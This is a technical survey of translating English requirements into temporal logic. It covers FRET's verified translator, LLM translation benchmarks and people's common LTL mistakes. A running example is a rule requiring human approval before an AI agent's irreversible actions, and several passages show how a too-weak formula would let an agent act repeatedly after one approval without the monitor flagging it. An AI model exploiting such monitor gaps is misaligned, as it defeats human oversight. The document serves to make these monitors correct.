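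The framework caught a fault in the past-time formula for "within n steps". The formula required that, if no response had come since the trigger, the trigger was fewer than n steps ago. On one trace, the condition triggered at steps 1 and 4 with a limit of four steps, so a response to the first trigger was due by step 5. None came, but the formula was true because the count had restarted at the second trigger. In the aircraft example, the system could have satisfied the formula without ever warning about an intruder that kept leaving and re-entering the zone. The repaired formula looks back exactly n steps, as Y³ does above.

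The oracle tests can expose a fault in either formula, even one that both share, but only if the fault shows up on a generated trace. The equivalence check covers every trace of the chosen length, but it only compares the formulas with each other, so it can't detect a fault that both share.

For example, the approval rule could be written as "Agent shall before irreversible_action satisfy human_approval", using the timing "before", which was later added to FRET. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses this timing for a robot that helps people dress, which must dress the person correctly before the task counts as complete. The formula FRET generated there puts the first event at a strictly earlier step than the second. A faulty translator might turn the approval sentence into H(a → O h) and ¬a W h. These are the past and future forms of reading A, so they would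 pass the equivalence check, but both would be too weak because they permit an action at the same step as the first approval. A single test on the trace ah would reveal the mistake.

Neither check helps if the oracle implements the wrong semantics for the language, or if a fault appears only on longer traces or with untested durations.

### A proof for traces of every length

Conrad and colleagues removed the limits on length and duration for the past-time formulas. Using the theorem prover PVS, they defined the set of finite traces that each FRETish requirement permits. The scope gives a list of intervals, the condition picks out trigger points within each one, and the timing determines where the response must hold. With "always", for example, it must hold from the first trigger to the end of the interval. PVS then checked a proof that a trace belongs to this set exactly when it satisfies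 the formula from FRET's algorithm. Conrad and colleagues knew of no other tool for structured English that had a machine-checked proof.

By then FRET had ten timings and 160 templates. The proof treats each timing and each scope separately and then combines the results, rather than going through the templates one by one. A new timing or scope therefore needs only one new lemma.

The proof still relies on the PVS definition of FRETish semantics as its reference. To check that definition, Conrad and colleagues compared an executable version of it with FRET's oracle on 10,000 test cases. Its agreement with the intended meaning of FRETish has therefore been tested rather than proved. The theorem also applies to their PVS model of the algorithm, not to FRET's program code.

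The proof work uncovered two mistakes in the published description of the algorithm, though the code handled both cases correctly. One mistake made some "eventually" requirements fail when they applied only after a mode that never occurred, although they should have been trivially true. The other overlooked modes that are already active at the first step. Conrad and colleagues also found ambiguities in the diagrams FRET uses to explain requirements, and the developers fixed them.

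They advise testing first and proving afterwards, because proofs take considerable effort, which would have been wasted on a semantics with substantial errors. They left the future-time formulas and infinite traces for later. For the future-time formulas, it would be enough to prove that they are equivalent to the past-time formulas at every trace length.

### Rewriting requirements without changing them

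Engineers keep editing requirements after formalising them, and the previous version is then the obvious reference for an equivalence test. In *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022) worked with 42 FRETish requirements for the software controller of a civilian aircraft engine. Nine definitions, such as what counts as a sensor fault, appeared 132 times in total, so changing one could mean many edits. The researchers gave each definition its own requirement and used its name everywhere else, a kind of reorganisation that programmers call refactoring.

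To check whether the meaning had changed, they replaced the arithmetic terms with Boolean variables, had FRET translate the old and new versions, and compared the formulas in Spot. Of 30 requirements, 24 were equivalent to their originals. The other six entailed their originals but were not entailed by them. Each of those six originals had covered only some of the engine's three control objectives (settling time, overshoot and steady-state error), while its replacement covered all three.

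Each of the six new requirements is too strong when compared with a single old requirement, but each replaced three. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that the required behaviour is the same overall. That is plausible, and Spot could have tested it directly by comparing each new requirement with the conjunction of the three it replaced.

Replacing arithmetic with Boolean variables also removes facts such as that x > 5 implies x > 3, so Spot may report a difference that could never arise in practice. A verdict of "equivalent" is still reliable as long as each variable stands for the same term in both versions, which the people doing the replacement have to ensure.

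### Getting from the author's sentence to FRETish

All these guarantees start from a FRETish sentence. A person has to write it, or check it if a language model writes it, as in work by Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues. That person could misunderstand the word "when", for example. A NASA tutorial includes the question, for several autopilot rules, of whether a condition counts at every step where it holds or only when it becomes true. In FRETish, "when", "if" and "upon" all have the second meaning. If a condition holds for two steps, the system complies even if it responds only at the first.

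In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues describe a mistake they made when writing an autopilot rule in FRETish. The rule was that if the aircraft's roll angle is greater than 30 degrees when the roll-hold mode engages, the autopilot must set its reference to 30 degrees in the same direction. Their first version began with "if". Using FRET's simulator, they found that it required the response only at the first of two consecutive steps, when they had meant both. Checking the translator could not have revealed the mistake, because it had correctly translated the wrong sentence.

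The second version used "always" and an if–then condition. The two versions would have been equivalent if the variable for "engagement" were true for only one step each time, so the choice between them also depended on grounding. A third version expressed the engagement through the scope field and captured the rule, but the model of the autopilot violated it by using the roll angle from the previous step. The team wrote a fourth version that required this behaviour, and a model checker proved that the model satisfied it. But the team believed the error was in the model, so this proof does not show that the autopilot obeys the original rule.

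FRET is designed to help people notice such problems. It explains requirements in words and diagrams and includes a simulator, as Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added an extension for probabilities and the word "whenever", for conditions that count at every step where they are true. People writing requirements can now express either meaning, but they still have to realise there is a choice.

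Omitting a field can be just as misleading, because FRET interprets a missing timing as "eventually". One of the engine requirements is "if sensorFaults & trackingPilotCommands Controller shall satisfy controlObjectives". Formally, the controller only has to meet its objectives at the trigger or at some point after it, though many readers would take the requirement to cover the whole period of the fault.

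The case studies suggest that most of the risk lies in this human step. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues captured 69 of 74 Lockheed Martin requirements with seven of the 112 templates. Three quarters used the simplest one, "shall always satisfy", for which the translator puts H in front of the response. The translator can get very little wrong there, but the author can still choose the wrong template or write the wrong response.

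Formalising can also change the requirements themselves. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects with between 20 and 121 FRETish requirements each. The engine project started with 14 English requirements and reached 42 through test cases and discussions with the industrial partner. For a planetary-style inspection rover, seven requirements needed "for all" or "there exists", which FRETish lacks, so the researchers used stand-in variables.

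Chakraborty and colleagues turned 146 requirements for the dressing robot into 117 distinct FRETish ones. This took about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, spread over ten weeks. The expert decided from experience, for example, that "timely" meant within 30 seconds in one requirement and within 5 clock ticks in another.

Two of their requirements had identical FRETish translations. One original required the robot to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and the other required it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. The shared translation covers only what happens once the robot has detected speech, so it omits the duty to listen. Chakraborty and colleagues found the overlap by matching the text exactly, which misses equivalent requirements with different wording. An automata test would find those too, but it would also classify this pair as equivalent,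 so someone would have to check the original English to see that a requirement was missing.

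## Language models graded against a reference formula

FRET's developers could test its translator template by template because its users write restricted English. A language model accepts any sentence, so researchers test it on samples. They collect sentences that already have a reference formula, ask the model to translate them, and count how many outputs are equivalent to the reference. Published scores range from under 10% to 100%. Better models and easier sentences explain some of that spread, but much of it comes from which outputs the researchers count and how much of the task they leave to the model.

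### Seven models checked with NuSMV

Danso and colleagues used 447 sentences for their main test, 306 from a study of how people misread LTL and 141 from textbooks. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven date from 2025 or earlier. Each sentence came with a list of the propositions to use, and NuSMV checked whether the model's formula and the reference formula entailed each other.

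The researchers wrote three prompts, which they call interfaces:

- The minimal prompt only lists the symbols for the operators.
- The detailed prompt adds a grammar and defines every operator except until, which it only names.
- The Python prompt contains a short program that evaluates formulas on traces. The model fills in one missing variable so that the program prints "TRUE" for exactly the traces that satisfy the sentence.

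With the Python prompt, a model would write G(a → h) as `Always(LImplies(AtomicProposition("a"), AtomicProposition("h")))`. The nested calls show the scope of every operator, and a converter then turns the expression into ordinary LTL. The researchers ran each prompt without examples, with three examples, and with one round in which the model revised its own answer.

On average, 24.37% of outputs were equivalent to the reference, and about half were well formed. The best result in the summary table is 72.13%, for Claude with the Python prompt.

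### Why the average and the best case are so far apart

The appendix gives counts for every run, and their totals explain most of the gap. An output is unusable if it is malformed or its propositions don't match those of the reference.

| Model | Outputs | Unusable | Equivalent, share of all | Equivalent, share of usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,277 | 31 | 60% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,113 | 30 | 58% | 60% |
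| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7,484 | 4,102 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 2,417 | 65 | 51% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7,573 | 4,281 | 20% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2,471 | 74 | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,335 | 343 | 20% | 23% |

Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash account for 94% of the unusable outputs. Their runs each contain 762 to 875 outputs for only 447 sentences, and more than half of each run's outputs are unusable. The other five models have 365 to 436 outputs per run, and at least 85% of them are well formed. The higher counts look as if they combine a failed batch with a successful one, though Danso and colleagues do not explain them. Either way, the finding that only half the outputs were well formed is weak evidence about language models in general.

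Across the seven models, 30% of all outputs and 47% of usable outputs were equivalent to the reference formula. Neither figure matches the published average of 24.37%.

The summary table's best scores seem to leave out unusable outputs. For a second test, on 294 sentences about the past, the best scores match the counts only if those outputs are dropped. On the main test, the highest rate obtainable from the counts is 65% (269 of 414 usable outputs, for Claude with the Python prompt), so the 72.13% remains unexplained. A reasonable summary is that the best of these models got about six in ten usable formulas right when someone else had chosen the propositions.

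Danso and colleagues describe the benefit of the Python prompt as their most notable finding. Average equivalence was 46% with that prompt and 32% with each of the others. However, these averages cover different models, because the OpenAI models never received the Python prompt and two of the Gemini models received only that prompt. Only Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash were tested with all three, and the Python prompt clearly helped only Claude. Claude's share of usable outputs that were equivalent rose from 43% with the minimal prompt to 57% with the detailed one and 63% with Python. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 49%, 45% and 47%.

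The researchers write that equivalence was slightly lower for past-time formulas than for future-time ones, but their averages for past-time formulas are 6 to 13 points higher, depending on the prompt. That would be good news for people who write monitors, though the two sets of sentences differ and the past-time set may be easier.

### Too weak or too strong

The reference entailed 34.45% of the outputs, and 31.51% of the outputs entailed the reference. Both figures include the 24.37% that were equivalent to it. Subtracting those leaves 10.1% that were strictly weaker than the reference and 7.1% that were strictly stronger. The remaining 58% were unusable, or were too weak in some respects and too strong in others.

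Danso and colleagues interpret these numbers as "a tendency toward over-specification", which would normally mean that outputs forbid too much. By their own definitions, the numbers indicate the opposite. However, the results section calls the first figure soundness and the second completeness, while the notes to the summary table use "completeness" for the first direction. If the two columns were swapped somewhere, the researchers' interpretation would be right. Either way, the difference is only three points.

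A later run with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows a larger difference under the same labels. Given 56 of the sentences and no examples, the model produced 54 usable formulas. Of these, 25 were equivalent to the reference, 14 were too weak, 4 were too strong, and 11 were too weak in some cases and too strong in others.

An equivalence score counts all these errors equally, but they have different consequences for a safety rule. Suppose the approval rule is meant to require a new approval for every irreversible action (reading C), but the model writes a formula that requires only a first approval (reading A). That formula is too weak, because an agent could get approval to delete one file and then delete a hundred more, and the monitor would not flag it. If the rule is meant as reading A and the model writes reading C, the monitor would stop the agent at the second file even though one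 approval was meant to cover both.

Some verdicts remain reliable even when the formula is wrong. If a model checker proves that a system satisfies a formula that is too strong, the system also satisfies the reference. If a monitor reports a breach of a formula that is too weak, the system has also breached the reference. The opposite verdict is unreliable in each case, and neither verdict is reliable when a formula is too strong in some cases and too weak in others.

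A translator should not get credit for entailment in only one direction. Any reference formula entails a formula that permits every trace, so such a formula would count towards the 34.45% even though it enforces nothing.

Most of the errors Danso and colleagues describe concern the scope of temporal operators. The models nested operators wrongly, swapped "always" and "eventually", and mishandled phrases such as "after the last state in which x₁ holds".

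### Formulas with different propositions

The approval rule shows why an equivalence test needs a shared set of propositions. If the reference is ¬a W h, a model might instead define a single proposition u, "the agent takes an irreversible action that no human has approved", and write G ¬u. That is a fair translation of the sentence, but Spot and NuSMV would report that the formulas differ because they treat u, a and h as unrelated. Two formulas with no propositions in common can be equivalent only if both permit every trace or both permit none.

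The test becomes useful again once someone states how the vocabularies are related. For example, the assumption G(u ↔ (a ∧ ¬O h)) defines u as an action with no approval at that step or earlier. Under this assumption, G ¬u and ¬a W h are equivalent.

The model's choice of u still causes a practical problem, because a system that logs actions and approvals separately has no event called u. Danso and colleagues recommend that a translation show as much logical structure as the logic can express. For example, "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, but several models turned the whole sentence into one proposition.

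In a separate test on 144 sentences, five models had to pick out the phrases that should become propositions. They matched 62% of the reference phrases with a minimal prompt and 75% with a detailed one.

For the main test, the researchers avoided the problem by putting the list of propositions in the prompt. This ruled out models fine-tuned to accept only a sentence, because they cannot take the list as input. General-purpose models can read the list but do not always keep to it. Danso and colleagues suggest constrained decoding, which prevents a model from writing any symbol outside a given grammar. They also recommend that future fine-tuned translators accept a list of propositions as input.

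### How excluded outputs change a score

Danso and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 security requirements about topics such as login sessions and access control. The requirements came from a dataset that Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah presented in *VERIFY* (2026). For comparison, Danso's team used the 56 sentences from the main test.

The published percentages exclude unusable outputs, and the tables do not give the number of usable ones. That number can be inferred because each percentage must be a whole number of formulas divided by it. With the propositions supplied, all three security scores fit a denominator of 32, so 24 of the 56 outputs were excluded.

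| Sentences | Prompting | Published score | Equivalent / usable | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | three examples | 37.50% | 12 / 32 | 21% |
| Security | no examples | 53.12% | 17 / 32 | 30% |
| Security | self-revision | 59.38% | 19 / 32 | 34% |
| Comparison | three examples | 53.85% | 28 / 52 | 50% |
| Comparison | no examples | 46.30% | 25 / 54 | 45% |
| Comparison | self-revision | 50.94% | 27 / 53 | 48% |

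In the published scores, the model does better on security requirements than on the comparison sentences in two of the three settings. When all 56 sentences count, it does worse on security requirements in every setting, by 14 to 29 points.

The full counts also weaken Danso and colleagues' conclusion that supplying the propositions matters much more for security requirements than for the comparison sentences. When they did not supply the propositions, they matched the model's propositions to the reference by hand, and 35 or 36 outputs were usable. The numbers of equivalent formulas were then 16, 17 and 14, for a total of 47, compared with 48 when the propositions were supplied.

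Unusable outputs should arguably be reported separately. A parser or vocabulary check will reject them, so they waste time but cannot mislead anyone. Only wrong formulas that pass those checks can do harm. Someone deciding whether to trust the translator needs all three counts from the run without examples: 17 security formulas were right, 15 were usable but wrong, and 24 were unusable.

### When the formula comes before the sentence

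Most datasets start with a sentence, and somebody writes a formula for it. Quansah and colleagues started with formulas instead and produced more than 200,000 examples. A program generated random formulas, which the tool Spot checked and rewrote in a standard form. The researchers then gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 each formula and one of 13 domains, such as aerospace or home automation. The model invented a meaning for each proposition and wrote a sentence to match the formula.

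The reference here is certain to be a valid formula, but the sentence may not express it exactly. A translator that correctly translates an inaccurate sentence is marked wrong. The researchers reviewed 10,000 examples by hand and found errors in fewer than 1%. A second language model, Llama 3.3, judged over 97% of a larger sample to be correct. Quansah and colleagues warn that one language model may systematically miss another's mistakes.

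They then fine-tuned several small models on the dataset. The best, DeepSeek-Coder, produced an equivalent formula for 31.5% of sentences but an exact match for only 5.4%, so grading by exact match would have rejected about five out of six correct answers. Without the definitions of the propositions and the name of the domain, the score of a fine-tuned Llama 3 fell from 28.2% to 7.7%.

The researchers sorted 100 of Llama 3's errors by type. They attributed 41 to wrong scope and 28 to confusing similar operators, often until and weak until. One scope error is writing (G(p → q)) U r where the reference is G(p → (q U r)). The incorrect formula requires r to occur, so it forbids the trace in which nothing ever happens, which the reference permits. An r at the first step satisfies the incorrect formula immediately, so it also permits r, p, –, …, which the reference forbids.

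Only five of the 100 errors were malformed formulas. But in the main results, 26.4% of this model's outputs did not parse, so malformed formulas should make up more than a third of its errors. The breakdown may still be representative of the errors among formulas that parse.

*NeuroNL2LTL*, by two of the same researchers, uses this dataset to train a larger system. The system first writes a stiff English version of the formula, then converts it to LTL by fixed rules and uses Spot to reject formulas that either every trace or no trace satisfies. During training, it earns a reward for passing these checks. 86.2% of its outputs pass, but only 27.8% are equivalent to the reference, so about two out of three formulas that pass don't match the reference.

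The checks cannot do much better than this, because a wrong formula is usually neither contradictory nor empty. Still, equivalence fell to 18.2% without the reward, even though the reward never compares an output with the reference. Of the formulas that passed the checks after a repair, 18.4% were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

General-purpose models did worse on this dataset. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. The most common failure was using the wrong propositions or inventing new ones. *NeuroNL2LTL* does not compare its system with the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, which had scored 31.5% on a different split of the same data.

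These low scores are partly due to the dataset, because random formulas can nest operators in ways that people rarely need, which makes the English for them awkward. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would mistranslate a one-line approval rule.

### The right structure with the wrong objects

English and colleagues argue that published scores, often above 90% by exact match, are misleading because they measure only part of the task. In many tests, placeholders such as "prop_1" replace the propositions, so the model does not have to do any grounding.

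Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, tests the steps separately. Its three settings are a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. In one warehouse example, the formula has to use `deliver(bench, loading_dock)` for the phrase "drop off the long chair to the loading dock". Each example also includes one trace that satisfies the reference formula and one that violates it.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
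|---|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences with placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every proposition in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

These are the best scores for each step. The perfect scores come from T5, a small model fine-tuned for translation, and are less impressive than they look because the benchmark's sentences follow only 43 templates. Grounding was much harder. The researchers tried three OpenAI models, and giving them a full description of the setting helped in the warehouse but mostly lowered their scores elsewhere.

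The last row doesn't fit with the one above it. If the models grounded all the propositions correctly in at most 13% of warehouse sentences, it is hard to see how 46.2% of the final formulas could be equivalent to their references. The final scores probably come from the two example traces. Eight of the nine scores for complete systems are identical to the scores from a test that only checks whether a formula permits the good trace and forbids the bad one.

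English and colleagues propose this trace test as a substitute for comparison with a reference formula. The test can prove that a formula is wrong, but a wrong formula can still pass. For example, with h, a, –, … as the good trace and a, h, –, … as the bad one, readings A, B and C of the approval rule all pass, although one of them lets the agent act any number of times after a single approval and another requires a new approval each time.

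### Should a language model be the judge?

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* concerns ATL*, a logic for statements such as "the drone can guarantee that it will eventually return to base". It argues for using a language model as the grader instead of testing equivalence, for three reasons. The names of agents and propositions come from each request, so there is no shared model in which to evaluate the two formulas. A faithful translation may also use a different name for the same thing. Finally, testing equivalence in ATL* takes a lot of computation.

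The second reason is a real difficulty, and it can have a large effect on exact-match scores. Without examples, GPT-5.4 got 69.4% of translations right according to the chosen judge, but only 21.3% matched the reference exactly.

To test how reliable such judges are, the researchers compared the verdicts of six language models with two experts' labels on 599 translations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.99). Llama 3.3 agreed with the experts best, at 0.59, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.24 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.16. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

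Nearly all the problems came from differences in names. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected formulas that used `patient_discharged` where the reference had `discharged`, even when the rest of the formula matched, despite instructions to accept such changes. When both rejected a formula that Llama 3.3 had accepted, the experts sided with Llama 160 times and against it 26 times. The choice of judge therefore changes the results a great deal. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's own translations scored 85.6% when Llama 3.3 was the judge and 63.4% when GPT-5.4 was.

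These results support a different remedy from the one the study adopts. If most disagreements are about names, researchers can fix the names in advance, as Danso and colleagues did, and check the logic with an exact test. That test doesn't need a shared model, because equivalent formulas agree in every model. The remaining objection is the amount of computation it takes, which is a bigger problem for ATL* than for short LTL rules.

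Fixing the proposition names makes the task easier, since choosing propositions is part of formalising a requirement. Researchers who want to test that part too could have a person or a language model decide whether names such as `discharged` and `patient_discharged` refer to the same thing, and then use an automata test to compare the renamed formulas. This would limit the person or model to questions that an automata test can't settle.

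### Scores from newer models

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that current models, without special training, perform well enough to be useful assistants in a process that people supervise.

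One of their measures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct formulas out of five, pass@1 is 40%, pass@3 is 90% and pass@5 is 100%. The higher figures are useful only to someone who can pick out a correct attempt, and someone without a reference formula may not be able to.

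Even small models can do well on a narrow set of commands. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, count a translation as correct only if it is equivalent to the reference. Their translator for robots answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, rather than generating text. It fills in a formula from the answers, so every output is well formed. On three benchmarks it was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run on the same hardware. Like FRET, it can only produce formulas that its designers anticipated, though a second version builds nested formulas one level at a time.

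Language models' accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task. Translation is close to solved for short commands with known patterns and a fixed vocabulary. On freer sentences with the propositions supplied, the best models of 2024 and 2025 were right about six times in ten. GPT-5.4's score of 85.6% suggests that newer models do considerably better, but that test used a different logic and a language model as the judge. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the best accuracy now is probably higher.

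When the requirements come from real systems, the reference formulas can also be wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly (44%), and a system that first breaks each requirement into nested parts reached 88.4%. One requirement says that a navigation system must use the weighted average of two modules' readings unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o's formula was wrong, but the reference is also flawed. It uses "until", which requires the system to switch or the GPS signal to return eventually. "Unless" doesn't require either, so "weak until" would fit better. A model that used "weak until" would fail the equivalence test even though its formula was more accurate than the reference.

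## Little Tricky Logic: when people misread the reference

The scores in the previous section treat the reference formula as correct. But a person also had to translate the reference from English, and people get LTL wrong too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) trace their interest in this problem to a research talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's short introduction to LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues then surveyed students and researchers, and Danso and colleagues later took most of their main test sentences from that study.

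### The surveys

In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The questions that revealed the most misconceptions then went to 57 students from the following year, 29 researchers (most of whom worked on formal methods), and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants judged whether a trace satisfies a formula, described formulas in English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. The situations were simple, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

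| Share of answers that were wrong | Judging traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 14% | 24% | 47% |

A student's formula counted as correct if it was equivalent to the expected one, even if it was written differently. Writing formulas was the hardest task for every group, and it is the task people do when they create a reference.

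These rates are probably higher than the rates for everyday requirements, because the study used questions that people had already got wrong. Participants also had no tool for checking what their formulas meant. The figure for researchers writing formulas is based on only 58 answers.

### Common mistakes in writing and reading

Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors into a catalogue. In the table, r and b mean that the red or blue light is on.

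| Sentence | Correct formula | Typical wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(r → F b) | r → F b |
| Red is on in exactly one state | ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) |
| Red cannot stay on for three states in a row | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r) | G ¬X X X r |

The wrong formula for "whenever" lacks "always", so it applies only at the first step. It permits the sequence –, r, –, …, in which red comes on at the second step and blue never follows. This was the most common kind of mistake in writing formulas, and every question had at least one answer that left out "always". In the approval rule, the same mistake would turn G(a → h) into a → h, which leaves the agent free to do anything from the second step on.

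The wrong formula for "exactly one state" requires a last step with red on but permits earlier ones, so it accepts r, –, r, –, …. Another answer, (¬r U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r), is even weaker, though it looks more careful. Its left half means only that red comes on at some point. Its right half is true if red is off at any step, because an if–then statement with a false condition is true. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to F r ∧ F ¬r, which means red is on at least once and off at least once.

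The wrong formula for "three states in a row" comes from later work by the same group. Beginners who wrote it seem to have thought that each X also covers the steps it skips, but the formula forbids red from the fourth step onwards and puts no limit on the first three. It is too weak because it permits r, r, r, –, …, and too strong because it forbids –, –, –, r, –, ….

The most common mistake is leaving out part of the requirement. Half of the labels for the 57 students' wrong formulas (77 of 154) fall into two categories that consist mostly of missing constraints. A reference with such a fault is usually too weak, so the error is easy to miss.

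Readers most often misread "until". Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 in the last group, took it for weak until. One survey formula, (r U b) ∧ G r, means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Someone who makes this mistake would think it means only that red is always on, so they would accept the trace r, r, r, …, which violates the formula.

### Does training help?

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed three more groups. The first was UK students taking a course built around temporal logic on finite traces. The second was experts, mostly attendees of a symposium on the same subject. The third was US students who were beginners and answered one survey after reading a textbook chapter and another after a lecture.

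| Share of answers that were wrong | Judging traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium experts | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US beginners, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The lecture barely changed how often beginners wrote a wrong formula. The second survey was harder, which may hide some improvement. But it also had fewer respondents (24 instead of 31), and the students who left may have been the weaker ones.

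Longer study seems to help more. The 2023 UK students also took the 2022 study's survey on ordinary LTL and got 92% of it right. The 57 students in the 2022 study got about 76% right over the three tasks. The two courses differed in many ways besides the amount of training, so this is only suggestive.

Experts make these errors too. The symposium experts did worse than the UK students, though they had less time and no lecture beforehand. People also make mistakes specific to finite traces. One survey formula was G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)), and seven respondents described it as if a finite trace with red on could satisfy it. Each red step requires another red step two steps later, so the last red step in a finite trace always violates the formula. The formula is therefore equivalent to G ¬r on such traces.

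*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor based on the catalogue. The tutor alters a correct formula in the ways people typically get it wrong, offers the altered versions as multiple-choice answers, then gives more questions on whatever the learner finds difficult. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. A missing or imagined "always" was again the most common fault, at 29% of wrong answers. The researchers did not compare users' skills before and after using the tutor, so these figures don't show whether it reduces errors.

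### What a wrong reference does to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains the sentence "Red is on in exactly one state" with F(r ∧ X G ¬r) as its reference. A model that writes the correct formula fails, but the check also produces a distinguishing trace, r, –, r, –, …, and anyone who looks at it can see that the reference is wrong. The check produces no such trace when a model repeats the mistake, so that model passes and the error in the reference can go unnoticed.

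To see how much this can matter, take a benchmark of 100 unambiguous sentences of which 10 have wrong references.

| Translator | Matches among the 90 right references | Matches among the 10 wrong references | Score | Sentences translated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Repeats the reference writer's mistakes and makes others | 80 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Repeats the reference writer's mistakes only | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

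A score of 90 could therefore mean a true accuracy anywhere from 80 to 100, and the only way to score 100 is to reproduce all ten mistakes. In general, if a share w of the references is wrong, the true accuracy can differ from the score by up to w in either direction. The two can differ only where the reference is wrong, since no candidate there can both pass and be correct.

Wrong references distort comparisons between models more. They may raise one model's score and lower another's, so the higher-scoring model is guaranteed to be better only if the gap is more than 2w, which is 20 points when 10% of references are wrong. If people wrote references as the surveyed researchers did, with 28% wrong and nobody checking, a perfect translator would score 72%.

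These are worst cases. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, it will rarely match a wrong reference, and the score will mostly understate its accuracy. But Prasad, Austen and colleagues warn in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* that language models may have absorbed people's misconceptions, in which case a model passes some items by making the same error as the reference.

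Having a second person check each reference should catch many faults, because reading formulas is easier than writing them. But a reviewer who mistakes "until" for "weak until" would approve ¬a U h for an approval rule meant to let the agent wait forever. The second person could instead write a formula independently and test whether the two are equivalent. That catches one person's slips but not a mistake both people make, and in the follow-up study 14 people gave the same wrong formula for "exactly once".

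Specialists' comments on formulas need checking too. *Little Tricky Logic* calls G r U ¬r, a common wrong answer, unsatisfiable. By the definition of until, the formula is equivalent to ¬r, so it is true whenever red is off at the first step. The follow-up makes a similar mistake with G F ¬g, where g means that the green light is on. It describes the formula as if it guaranteed that green eventually stays off, but a light that blinks forever also satisfies it. Spot would have quickly caught either mistake. The error counts still stand, because both formulas are wrong answers to their questions.

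### Sentences with more than one fair reading

Some answers that differ from the reference are not mistakes. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues expected F b, but some students wrote ¬b ∧ F b because a light has to be off before it can turn on. The researchers called such answers reasonable variants. The 57 students' formulas included 18 of them, and without them the error rate would fall from 47% to about 41%. These variants almost disappeared after the researchers reworded the questions.

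The same difference between two formulas can come from a mistake in one setting and a fair reading in another. Some people wrongly believe that x U y requires x to become false when y becomes true. In English, whether "until" implies this depends on the sentence. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Nobody expects the docked robot to leave the moment it is charged, but most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. A translator could fairly write m U (d ∧ ¬m) for the motor, with m for "the motor is on" and d for "the robot is at its destination".

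A benchmark can handle ambiguity by listing a reference for every acceptable reading and passing a candidate that is equivalent to any of them. For the approval rule, the list might contain reading A (one approval is enough) and reading C (each action needs a new approval). This makes the grading fairer, but it doesn't settle which formula to give to a monitor.

### Requirements that nobody has settled

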